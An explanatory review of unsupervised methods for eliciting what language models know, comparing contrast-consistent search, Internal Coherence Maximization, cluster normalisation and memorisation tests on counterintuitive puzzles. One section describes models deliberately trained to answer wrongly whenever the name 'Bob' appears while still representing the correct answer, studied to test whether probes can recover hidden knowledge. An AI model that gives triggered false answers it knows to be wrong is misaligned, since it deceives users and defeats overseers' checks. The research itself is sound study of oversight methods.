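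In another test, the researchers put absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the search rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that a probe can recover information that a model's answers don't reflect. It is weaker evidence that a probe can find the correct answer when the model is imitating an error, because putting correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

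The probes also worked on tasks they were not trained on. Those trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8 percent across the datasets, which suggests that they detected something more general than sentiment.

Consistency may not be the main reason the method works. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which skips the loss and takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most. It reached 70.1 percent, so most of the success seems to come from pairing the statements and subtracting the averages. On these datasets, the most prominent difference between the paired statements is usually related to truth.

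*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss, so the case for the method has to rest on results. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* quotes an email in which Burns made that case, replying that in practice it seems "the method works rather than finding some weirder features". But a feature for popular opinion would not be weird in a model trained to predict what people write.

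Burns and colleagues note that the method also requires the model to be able to judge whether a statement is true, and to do so while processing it. A model that can solve the bat-and-ball problem only by writing out the algebra may not have the correct answer in its activations when it reaches the word "Yes". The probe could then find only the intuitive answer or something unrelated.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

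Wen and colleagues accept that many features can pass a consistency check, and their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, adds a second requirement. The labels must also have high mutual predictability, meaning that the model can predict each one from all the others. The method works with the model's predictions instead of its activations, and looks for the labelling D with the highest score:

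U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability. To calculate it, the method hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds the results. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

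A test of a hundred shopping problems with two claims each would have 200 labels. If the model gave each correct label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the others, P(D) would be 200 × ln 0.9, or about −21. For random labels, which the model could only guess, it would be 200 × ln 0.5, or about −139. Labels that follow a pattern the model recognises therefore score much higher. But the intuitive labels also follow a pattern, and if the model gave each of them a probability of 0.95, they would score about −10, higher than the correct ones. The formula doesn't measure truth, so this view depends on the correct labels being easier for the model to predict.

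Marking every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score subtracts contradictions. The method has a rule against two different answers to one question, and it also checks that comparisons don't say both that A is better than B and that B is better than A.

Two hundred claims have 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings, a number with 61 digits, so the method searches step by step:

1. It labels a few claims at random (usually eight) and repairs any contradictions.
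2. It picks another claim, preferring those related to claims it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. It repairs any contradictions that the new label has caused.
4. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

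The last rule comes from simulated annealing, a search technique modelled on the slow cooling of metal. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the search accepts a change that lowers U by 5 with a probability of about 61 percent at the first step and about 5 percent at the 128th. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape from a bad start. The search can also return to a claim and change its label.

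To repair a contradiction, the method tries every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and picks the one with the highest U. Suppose it has marked both the 10-cent claim and the 5-cent claim true. It can keep either claim or reject both, and which option scores best depends largely on the labels on the other problems. The method will tend to drop the 10-cent claim if those labels follow the correct arithmetic, and the 5-cent claim if they follow "subtract and stop".

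### A theory of why coherence works

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a mathematical explanation for why such methods succeed. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the joint probability the model assigns to them, which is the probability of the first answer times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. In information theory, a more probable message has a shorter description, so choosing the most coherent answers is a way of choosing the simplest hypothesis.

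What counts as simple depends on which probabilities one uses. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probabilities closest to the process that generated the data give the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation because it has learned from the largest sample of text. On this account, label-free methods are supervised by the text the model trained on.

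The theorem applies to a learner that has some correct labels and uses coherence to avoid overfitting them. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when coherence is enough for learning without any labels. The theorem's guarantee also depends on how well the model's probabilities match the source of the correct answers, and that match is doubtful for counterintuitive problems.

Krestnikov's experiments with larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, give a reason for concern. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong solutions, and the training text included one of them alongside the correct solution. When the models could learn which wrong solution to expect, the correct solution's share of the probability fell from about 5 points above an even split to about 7 points below. The correct solution was still more probable than the wrong one in the text, but the models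 no longer favoured the truth overall. The same could happen with "subtract and stop", which is an easy error to learn.

Qiu and colleagues also point out that Internal Coherence Maximization uses a slightly different measure, mutual predictability, which predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The difference could matter a great deal here. Suppose a model gives an 80 percent chance that the labels follow correct arithmetic and a 20 percent chance that they follow the intuitive subtraction, and any single label reveals which rule applies. The correct labelling then has the higher joint probability, 0.8 against 0.2. But both have perfect mutual predictability, because the other 199 labels always determine the last one. The two labellings would tie, and the result would depend on where the search began.

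### How Internal Coherence Maximization performed

Wen and colleagues ran their main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for arithmetic and the 70-billion-parameter model for most other tasks. The arithmetic problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Language models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the task was to judge whether each solution was correct.

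Without examples or further training, the base model judged about 48 percent of the solutions correctly, no better than guessing. After training on labels from Internal Coherence Maximization, it reached 77.0 percent, close to the 78.1 percent it reached with correct labels. Contrast-consistent search reached 67.0 percent. Labels from GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model trained with extensive human feedback, gave 75.1 percent.

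On TruthfulQA, the method's labels led to 90.9 percent accuracy, compared with 92.0 percent for correct labels. On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, the method reached 68.0 percent, while training on labels by individual people reached 65.5 percent.

Internal Coherence Maximization reached 79.7 percent accuracy on the blog posts, nearly as good as training with correct labels. The human annotators were right only about 60 percent of the time, and prompting the model with their labels gave worse results than Internal Coherence Maximization did.

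Wen and colleagues also started the search with only wrong labels. On TruthfulQA, with the smaller model, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search corrected many of its early mistakes. This supports the view that the search tends toward correct labels even from a bad start. A similar experiment on the shopping problems would be a harder test, because eight wrong labels there would all be examples of the subtraction rule.

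Another experiment compared the method's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. The method's labels worked better as examples for the model, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they match the model's understanding of the task more closely. If so, the remaining mistakes also fit that understanding. This is reassuring when the model's understanding is sound, but on a counterintuitive problem the intuitive wrong answer might fit it too.

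In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues used a faster variant of the method to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used the variant to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) on those labels, and used its scores to train the assistant. On average, the assistant performed as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where answers are easiest to check, possibly because people's labels are more reliable on those subjects.

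Wen and colleagues designed a task to make the method fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and treated that poem as the better one. They gave the model no hint of this preference, and the method did no better than chance. Coherence alone was not enough, even though the sun rule is simple, consistent and easy to predict from a few examples. The search finds concepts that the model already connects with the question, and poem quality has no particular connection with the sun.

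The outcome on the bat-and-ball problem depends on what the model connects with the word "true". Correct arithmetic is an obvious candidate, which is the strongest reason to expect the method to succeed. The answer people usually give is another, and the poem experiment cannot show which one the model would choose.

### Simpler methods on the same data

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of Internal Coherence Maximization produce its results. They measured how much each simpler method closed the gap between the scores of an unaided model and one given correct labels. For example, if a model scores 50 percent unaided and 70 percent with correct labels, a method that reaches 65 percent closes three-quarters of the gap.

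Showing the model a couple of examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap, depending on the dataset. The labels carried no information, so the examples can only have helped by making the task and its format clearer. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought the model within a percentage point of its performance with correctly labelled ones. On GSM8K, the model reached about 61 percent with random labels and about 68 percent with correct ones.

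The researchers closed most of the remaining gap by combining two other methods. The first was bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims and is then given those labels as examples when it labels more. The second was to remove contradictions after each round by keeping the answer the model was most confident in. Together, they closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap with examples in the prompt, and 91 to 99 percent with further training.

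None of these methods calculates mutual predictability, though bootstrapping may increase it indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones. After seeing follow-up work, one co-author added a note below the online summary by Wen and colleagues, saying they were "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". The results fit a simpler explanation, in which the model already leans towards the correct answers and needs only a clear task and some feedback from its own guesses. On a counterintuitive problem, the same feedback could strengthen a lean towards the wrong answer. If most of the model's first guesses followed "subtract and stop", the next round would begin with many examples of that rule.

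Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method, even with its published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before it finished labelling 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65 percent and fell to about 60 percent. A researcher without correct labels could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which may have made the unaided models look worse than they were. In the new tests, the unaided model was right about 75 percent of the time on the blog posts, which left little room for any method to improve on it.

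The simple label-free methods stopped keeping up with training on correct labels when there was more data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points, while these methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger training runs teach the model new things as well as draw out what it already knows. They did not test Internal Coherence Maximization at this scale.

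### Which datasets contain a popular wrong answer

Good results on these datasets support the view only where a popular wrong answer was available for the methods to choose. Most of the datasets offer nothing of the kind:

| Dataset | What makes a label correct | Is there a popular wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews and article topics | The review's sentiment or the article's subject | No, people can usually tell |
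| Inference, story endings, factual questions and common sense | Agreed answers to everyday questions | None measured |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | None measured; the wrong solutions came from language models |
| Alpaca | A majority vote of four people | No, the popular answer counts as correct |
| Blog posts | The author's stated gender | Possibly, if people share misleading stereotypes |
| Poems | A private preference for the sun | No, the rival is the model's own idea of a good poem |
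| TruthfulQA | Facts | Yes, common misconceptions |

Canavan and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that the usual test datasets often lack any feature more prominent than truth. Shrivastava and colleagues also call their own conditions idealised, and warn that the methods may fail where "some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong".

GSM8K is closest in subject to the shopping problems, but its wrong solutions need not share a rule. One may contain a multiplication error, and another may come from misreading the question. The correct solutions all follow the same arithmetic, which makes them more predictable than the wrong ones. They would lose that advantage if the wrong solutions all followed the rule "subtract and stop".

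The blog post results show that a method can do better than people, but not that it can avoid a mistake that people share. An accuracy of 60 percent could mean that the annotators mostly guessed, or that they agreed with one another and were often wrong. Wen and colleagues collected five judgements on each pair of posts but do not report how often the annotators agreed on the wrong answer.

TruthfulQA provides the best evidence for this view, because its wrong answers are ones that many people believe, but its consistency check reveals part of the solution. As Shrivastava and colleagues explain, Wen and colleagues built the check from the correct labels, so all the false answers to a question must receive the same label. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. A model that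 recognises one of these as false automatically gets the others right.

However, the leak cannot explain the whole result, because performance on TruthfulQA was only moderately worse when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency check. So label-free methods can sometimes select true answers over popular false ones, at least when the model knows the relevant facts. In the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast, the model has to work out the correct answer, while the wrong one takes a single subtraction.

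## The view that label-free methods find the most prominent answer

The intuitive answers to the shopping problems fit together as well as the correct ones do, so something other than coherence must determine which set a label-free method returns. One view is that the method returns the most prominent answers. A feature's prominence is how strongly it shapes the model's activity, whether or not it concerns truth. If the result of one quick subtraction shapes that activity more strongly than the result of a longer derivation, the method will return the intuitive answer, 10 cents.

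Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google argued for this view in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). To support it, they proved two theorems about the loss in contrast-consistent search and ran experiments in which they planted irrelevant features in prompts.

### Why the loss fits any feature

Take any yes-or-no property of a question and call it h, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. It need not have anything to do with truth. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" statement the probability p⁺ = h and the "No" statement the probability p⁻ = 1 − h. The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues is that this probe has the lowest possible loss, whatever h is. The proof consists of putting these values into the two terms of the loss:

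[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

[the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]² = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

The second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so one of h and 1 − h is always 0. Neither term can be negative, so no probe can get a total below 0. The method answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives h again.

For the shopping problems, let h be 1 when the question proposes the price T − D. The probe then outputs yes for "Does the ball cost 10 cents?" and no for "Does the ball cost 5 cents?", and its loss is zero. A probe that gets every price right also has zero loss.

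Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect ones. Start with any probe and any set of answers you would like it to give. Wherever the two disagree, replace both of the probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The probe now gives the answers you wanted, and its loss has not changed. (This requires a small repair to the original loss, which treats probabilities near 0 as confident but not those near 1.)

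The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the model's activations, which may not be able to express h. This restriction is weak on a small test. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that probing datasets often contain fewer examples than the model has activations. With a hundred shopping problems and several thousand activations, some weighted sum would match almost any labelling of those problems. Training will reach only one of these labellings, depending on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. The theorems therefore remove a reason to expect the correct labelling, but they don't give any reason to expect the intuitive one.

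### Why training favours prominent features

The case for prominence rests on what the loss rewards in practice. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain the connection with a short formula. Suppose a direction in the activations gives the "Yes" statement of each pair a score X and the "No" statement a score Y, and both scores average zero. The variance of the difference, a measure of how widely it spreads, is:

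Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, meaning the probe is confident. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, meaning the probe is consistent. A direction along which paired statements differ widely therefore tends to do well on both parts of the loss.

Schouten and Bloem tested how much each part of the loss matters by removing one part at a time and training probes on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. On five datasets where the full method was 87 to 100 percent accurate, probes trained for confidence alone reached 81 to 100 percent. Probes trained for consistency alone, the part that the philosophical argument about truth is based on, reached only 60 to 70 percent. The confidence term matters much more because it pulls the probe towards directions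 with high variance.

They also found a dataset where the most prominent direction was not truth, although nobody had deliberately added a competing feature. Each question in COPA, a test of common sense, describes an event and asks which of two statements is the more likely cause or effect. For example, one question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. The direction with the strongest contrast tracked how pleasant the answers were. After a sentence about a host serving dinner, the answer that the guests went hungry scored at one end, and the answer that they were gracious scored at the other. The second-strongest direction chose the right answer 70 percent of the time, while contrast-consistent search averaged 59 percent.

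### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on models that are now several generations old: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (11 billion), and a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. Besides contrast-consistent search, they tested principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that takes the direction along which paired activations differ most, and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

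The first experiment tested whether contrast-consistent search, PCA and k-means could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the unmodified reviews well but did no better than chance once the words were added. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some of them perfectly.

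This result is puzzling because the methods look for differences within pairs, and both statements in a pair end in the same random word. Laurito and colleagues suggest that a model can represent a combination of two features as a separate direction. One such combination is present when "positive" comes with "Banana" or "negative" comes with "Shed", and absent otherwise. Like truth, it differs between the two statements in every pair, and subtracting the averages does not remove it.

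The effect varied across models and tasks. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means found the right topics in Chinchilla despite the random words. The random words also had less effect on the instruction-trained model.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods recovered Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. The instruction-trained model showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

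This result could mean that the methods pick up what somebody believes, but Farquhar and colleagues offer another explanation that fits equally well. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once at the end, and the probe may only be detecting whether the two words match. If so, Alice's opinion is as superficial a feature as "Banana", and we can learn little from the experiment about how prominent a real belief would be.

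The third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text in question. Worked examples in the prompt showed her naming each text's topic correctly unless it was about a company, when she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while judging other topics well. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topics, and the instruction-trained model remained accurate throughout. Alice's answer in this experiment is the closest of the three to an intuitive answer, because a model has to work it out from the content of the text, but this experiment also has the weakest results.

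In a test without a planted feature, Farquhar and colleagues found that the methods did better on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test with the open model Mistral 7B on CommonClaim, a dataset with many statements built around misconceptions. With the instructions, accuracy rose from 66 to 79 percent for PCA and from 66 to 73 percent for contrast-consistent search. A probe trained on correct labels reached 81 percent with or without the instructions.

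Under either prompt, the model's activations contained the information needed to reject the misconceptions, since the labelled probe could read it. The instructions only made that information easier to find without labels. A test on the bat-and-ball problem could likewise give different results depending on whether the prompt warns against hasty answers.

### Arithmetic and politics

Canavan and colleagues tested a newer model for the same weakness, using a wider range of methods, including some that prompt the model instead of probing it. The model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, judged each claim without a chain of thought. In the arithmetic test, each prompt contained a GSM8K problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model judged whether the first solution was more correct than the second.

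The researchers then added one of three features to the prompts, always favouring or marking one of the two solutions at random:

| Added feature | How it appeared | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | A professor said the answer was the one in the chosen solution | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The chosen solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation | Accuracy stayed within 5 points |
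| Tense | The chosen solution was in the past or future tense | Accuracy stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues infer that the opinion is the most prominent of the three features and the tense is the least prominent. They did not measure prominence separately in this test, so the ranking restates the results and cannot explain them. A professor's opinion is also some evidence, and a model that has no information that this professor was right only half the time might reasonably give it some weight. Still, the small effects of punctuation and tense show that a feature a method could use in principle will often do no harm.

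The second test used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, without adding anything to them. The researchers used labels for both accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When they asked in the prompt whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. When they asked directly whether the statement was factually correct, most methods' answers still matched the political labels better.

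An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the facts needed to check an obscure claim by a politician, though, and political leaning is much easier to detect from the wording. The methods may have detected political leaning instead of accuracy partly because the model contained little information about whether the claims were true.

A further experiment used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapping, in which the model's own labels serve as examples for the next round, ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. This rule was simple and consistent, but nothing in the data indicated that it matched the truth.

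Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of Internal Coherence Maximization because it takes less compute and Shrivastava and colleagues had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy. The methods could still behave differently when a rival feature is present, so this evidence bears only indirectly on Internal Coherence Maximization.

### Two attempts at a remedy

The same researchers tried two ways to make the methods more reliable. One was to add labels from a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. They trained a probe on the easy labels and the contrast-consistent search loss at the same time, hoping the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features.

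The other remedy was to combine many probes, in case one of them had found the truth. They took 128 or 256 directions, at random or from the top PCA components, and added up their scores. Some versions weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the rest, somewhat like a majority vote. Others weighted it by how well it did on the easy labels, and so used both remedies.

Only the combined PCA probes followed accuracy more than politics on LIAR. They failed on a collection of comments from news sites. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the answers followed the comment's general toxicity at least as closely as its sexual explicitness. None of the new methods worked reliably across the tests.

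Labels on easy questions would probably do less to filter out a probe for the intuitive answer than a probe for political leaning. Political leaning is irrelevant to which of two numbers is larger, so a probe for it should score badly on that question and receive little weight. A probe for what people would say should score very well, because people can compare numbers, but it would still give the wrong price for the ball in the bat-and-ball problem.

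### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove prominent features before training a probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, works in three steps:

1. For each pair, it averages the activations of the "Yes" and "No" statements. The difference between the two statements largely cancels out, leaving what they have in common, such as the word "Banana".
2. It sorts these averages into clusters of similar pairs.
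3. It subtracts the average activations and adjusts for their spread within each cluster separately, instead of over the whole dataset.

In the random-word experiment, the method should place the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another. The distracting combination of word and answer then has the same pattern in every pair of a cluster, so the subtraction removes it. The table gives the accuracy on Mistral 7B:

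| Test | Probe trained on correct labels | Contrast-consistent search | The same, with clusters | PCA | The same, with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 94% | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 85% | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 81% | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% |

The method helped a great deal against random words, and it helped contrast-consistent search against Alice's stated opinion. It made no difference on the misconceptions in CommonClaim, and Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable gain from it on their arithmetic problems with a professor's opinion.

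Laurito and colleagues also cast some doubt on the original results. Even without clustering, few of their probes on Mistral 7B followed Alice's stated opinion, although her opinion did distract probes on other models. They could not reproduce the result for her implied opinion, as the standard method stayed accurate on all three models they tried. Prominent features thus seem to distract probes, but less consistently than the 2023 experiments suggested.

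Cluster normalisation might do harm on the shopping problems. Suppose the clusters separate questions that propose the correct price from questions that propose the intuitive one. "Yes" is always true and "No" always false in the first cluster, and the reverse holds in the second. Subtracting the averages within each cluster would remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between tempting and untempting.

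The ordinary subtraction might not remove truth completely. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on arithmetic solutions that were all wrong, where the subtraction should have removed truth in the same way, but these probes did at least as well as probes trained on a balanced set. Probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse.

### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) give a more encouraging reply in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make mistakes that followed a rule when the name "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for instance, the rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. Using eight base models and 12 sets of questions, they trained 96 models.

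The researchers tested whether a probe could read the correct answer from a model's activations while the model was giving Bob's wrong one. They fitted probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. They then measured how far each method closed the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's labels and one that had learned the correct labels. The best probes trained with labels closed 75 percent of this gap. Contrast-consistent search and PCA, which use no labels, each closed 54 percent. So a model can still represent the correct answer while it gives a wrong one, and a label-free method can recover a good part of that information.

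The result depended on fitting the probes to easy, truthful cases. When Mallen and colleagues fitted the label-free probes to all the data, including Bob's contexts, contrast-consistent search closed only 15 percent of the gap and PCA 36 percent. On addition, the figure for contrast-consistent search fell from 73 to 38 percent. To get the better results, a researcher has to know in advance which cases are trustworthy, and that knowledge is a form of supervision.

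Two features of the study limit what it can show about intuitive answers. The models were trained on both correct and wrong answers, so training encouraged them to represent both, whereas a base model may never work out the correct price of the ball. The name "Bob" also marked every context in which the models would make mistakes. One set of questions did involve a tempting error, in which Bob assumed that a region's largest city was its capital. But the models had trouble learning that rule, which left too small a gap for the results to mean much.

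### From planted features to intuitive answers

An obvious objection to most of these experiments is that researchers planted the features that misled the methods. Farquhar and colleagues concede that real datasets would not contain anything as blatant as "Banana" and "Shed". The results on COPA and LIAR weaken the objection, because pleasantness and political leaning were already in the text. In both cases, though, the competing feature was a general quality of the wording. An intuitive answer is a particular number that comes from the content of the problem, and no word in the prompt marks it.

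The theorems cover any property of a question, so they apply to the intuitive answer too. The pull towards directions with high variance should also apply, because it comes from the loss and not from the kind of feature. But none of the experiments show that the intuitive answer is prominent. A model only has to register a word to represent "Banana", whereas to represent 10 cents as the tempting price, it has to subtract $1.00 from $1.10 and compare the result with the price in the question. Some of the planted features lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 points and others hardly lowered them, so any claim about where an intuitive answer belongs in that range would be a guess.

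A label-free method could also find what the model itself judges to be true and still return 10 cents, if the model has not done the algebra. Removing distractions would not help in that case, but letting the model write out its reasoning first might.

A probe trained on correct labels could distinguish the two cases. If it is trained on some shopping problems and then judges new ones correctly, the activations contain the correct answer, and a label-free method that misses it has found something more prominent instead. If the labelled probe also fails, the model has probably not computed the answer in a form that a simple probe can read. The claims would have to include wrong prices that are not intuitive, such as 20 cents for the ball. Otherwise the probe could succeed just by rejecting the intuitive price.

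## The view that famous puzzles test memory

Most people who try the bat-and-ball problem say the ball costs 10 cents. But almost anyone who writes about the problem gives the solution, 5 cents, so the correct answer may be the more common one in a model's training data. If a label-free method marks 5 cents as true, the model may have worked out the answer or memorized it.

If the model has memorized the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, the puzzle can't test the other two views. A method that finds the labels that fit together best and a method that returns the most prominent answer would both return 5 cents, so a correct answer would show only that the model had read about the puzzle.

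Researchers test for memorisation by changing the puzzle. A disguised version changes the story but keeps the structure and answer of the well-known (canonical) version, so a model that relies on familiar wording should do worse on it. An altered version looks like the original but has a different answer, so a memorised solution will be wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, instead of $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that answers 5 cents has given the memorised solution to the original puzzle.

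### The rise and fall of intuitive errors

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, prepared 150 new variants of the three questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test so that models could not just repeat published answers. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the intuitive answer is 40 cents. They gave the problems to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4 and to 500 people, 45 of whom they excluded for using outside help.

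| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The smallest models rarely gave the intuitive answer, because they hardly understood the questions. GPT-1 answered one of them with "a lot". The intuitive share rose to 21 percent in a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and to between 70 and 90 percent in the largest versions, well above the human rate. A model has to be able to subtract to reach the intuitive answer of 10 cents. The errors largely disappeared with ChatGPT. The newest of these models came out in early 2023, so the scores are out of date, but they show that the same problem can be too hard for a weak model, draw the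 intuitive error from a stronger one, and be easy for one stronger still.

Chain of thought explains part of the improvement. Nearly all of ChatGPT-3.5's replies, and 85 percent of ChatGPT-4's, included written reasoning, while the earlier models had answered in a phrase or a sentence. Telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra cut its intuitive answers from 80 to 29 percent, although it often made algebra mistakes and gave a different wrong answer. But ChatGPT-4 still solved 88 percent of the problems when it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues compare ChatGPT-4 to a person who has seen enough such puzzles to get them right without effort.

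The new wording prevented the models from recalling a particular number, but they could still have recalled a method. A model that has learned to halve the difference between the total and the "more than" amount can work out the price of the camera as easily as that of the ball. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the work, Hagendorff and Fabi thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on these puzzles specifically, and more likely that it had used written reasoning in general. OpenAI had not published enough detail to settle the matter.

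Recalling how to solve a puzzle undermines a test much less than recalling its answer, such as "5 cents". A model that applies the right formula to new numbers has the kind of knowledge that a label-free method is supposed to draw out, whereas knowing only the published answer doesn't help with the next problem.

### Changing the names and the story

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models depend on the familiar words of a puzzle. A token is a chunk of text, such as a word or part of one. A model has token bias if its answers shift in a predictable direction when some of the tokens change but the logic stays the same.

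One of their puzzles is to find the smallest number of races needed to identify the three fastest of 25 horses when only five can run at a time. They replaced the horses with bunnies and other animals. They also gave GPT-4 a solved example before a new Linda-type problem. In the case they show, GPT-4 solved the new problem when the example was about Linda but failed when the same example was about someone called Bob.

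Their statistical test uses matched pairs, each made up of an original problem and its reworded twin. It ignores pairs in which the model solves both or neither, and compares the number in which it solves only the original, n₁₂, with the number in which it solves only the twin, n₂₁. If the wording makes no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. The test statistic is:

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

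If a model solved only the original in 30 pairs and only the twin in 10, z would be −20/√40, or about −3.2, which would rarely happen by chance. GPT-4 and Claude both did significantly better with horses than with other animals.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most models are not yet genuine reasoners, but their standard is demanding. Given enough pairs, a model that solved 95 percent of the originals and 90 percent of the twins would fail the test. People would fail too, since they do much better on the puzzle about three prisoners than on the Monty Hall problem. The results show only that wording affects how well a model reasons.

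### Sixteen configurations in June 2026

Avena, Bet and Busoni, the mathematicians who wrote the fruit-market problem, ran the largest recent test of probability puzzles in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (2026). They tested models from eight companies, each with and without chain of thought, for a total of 16 configurations. They ran each configuration four times on each of 20 counterintuitive problems and 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook.

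On average, the models scored 0.96 out of 1 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest on the counterintuitive problems, at 0.84. Chain of thought made little difference on the standard exercises, where nine configurations scored above 0.99, but it helped considerably on the counterintuitive problems, where only Mistral Large 3 did not benefit.

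Avena and colleagues also compared well-known paradoxes with disguised versions of them. The models solved nearly all the original versions, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their scores fell by more than 20 percent on average on the disguised versions. Configurations without chain of thought, including GLM 5, Grok 4 and both Mistral models, had the weakest results.

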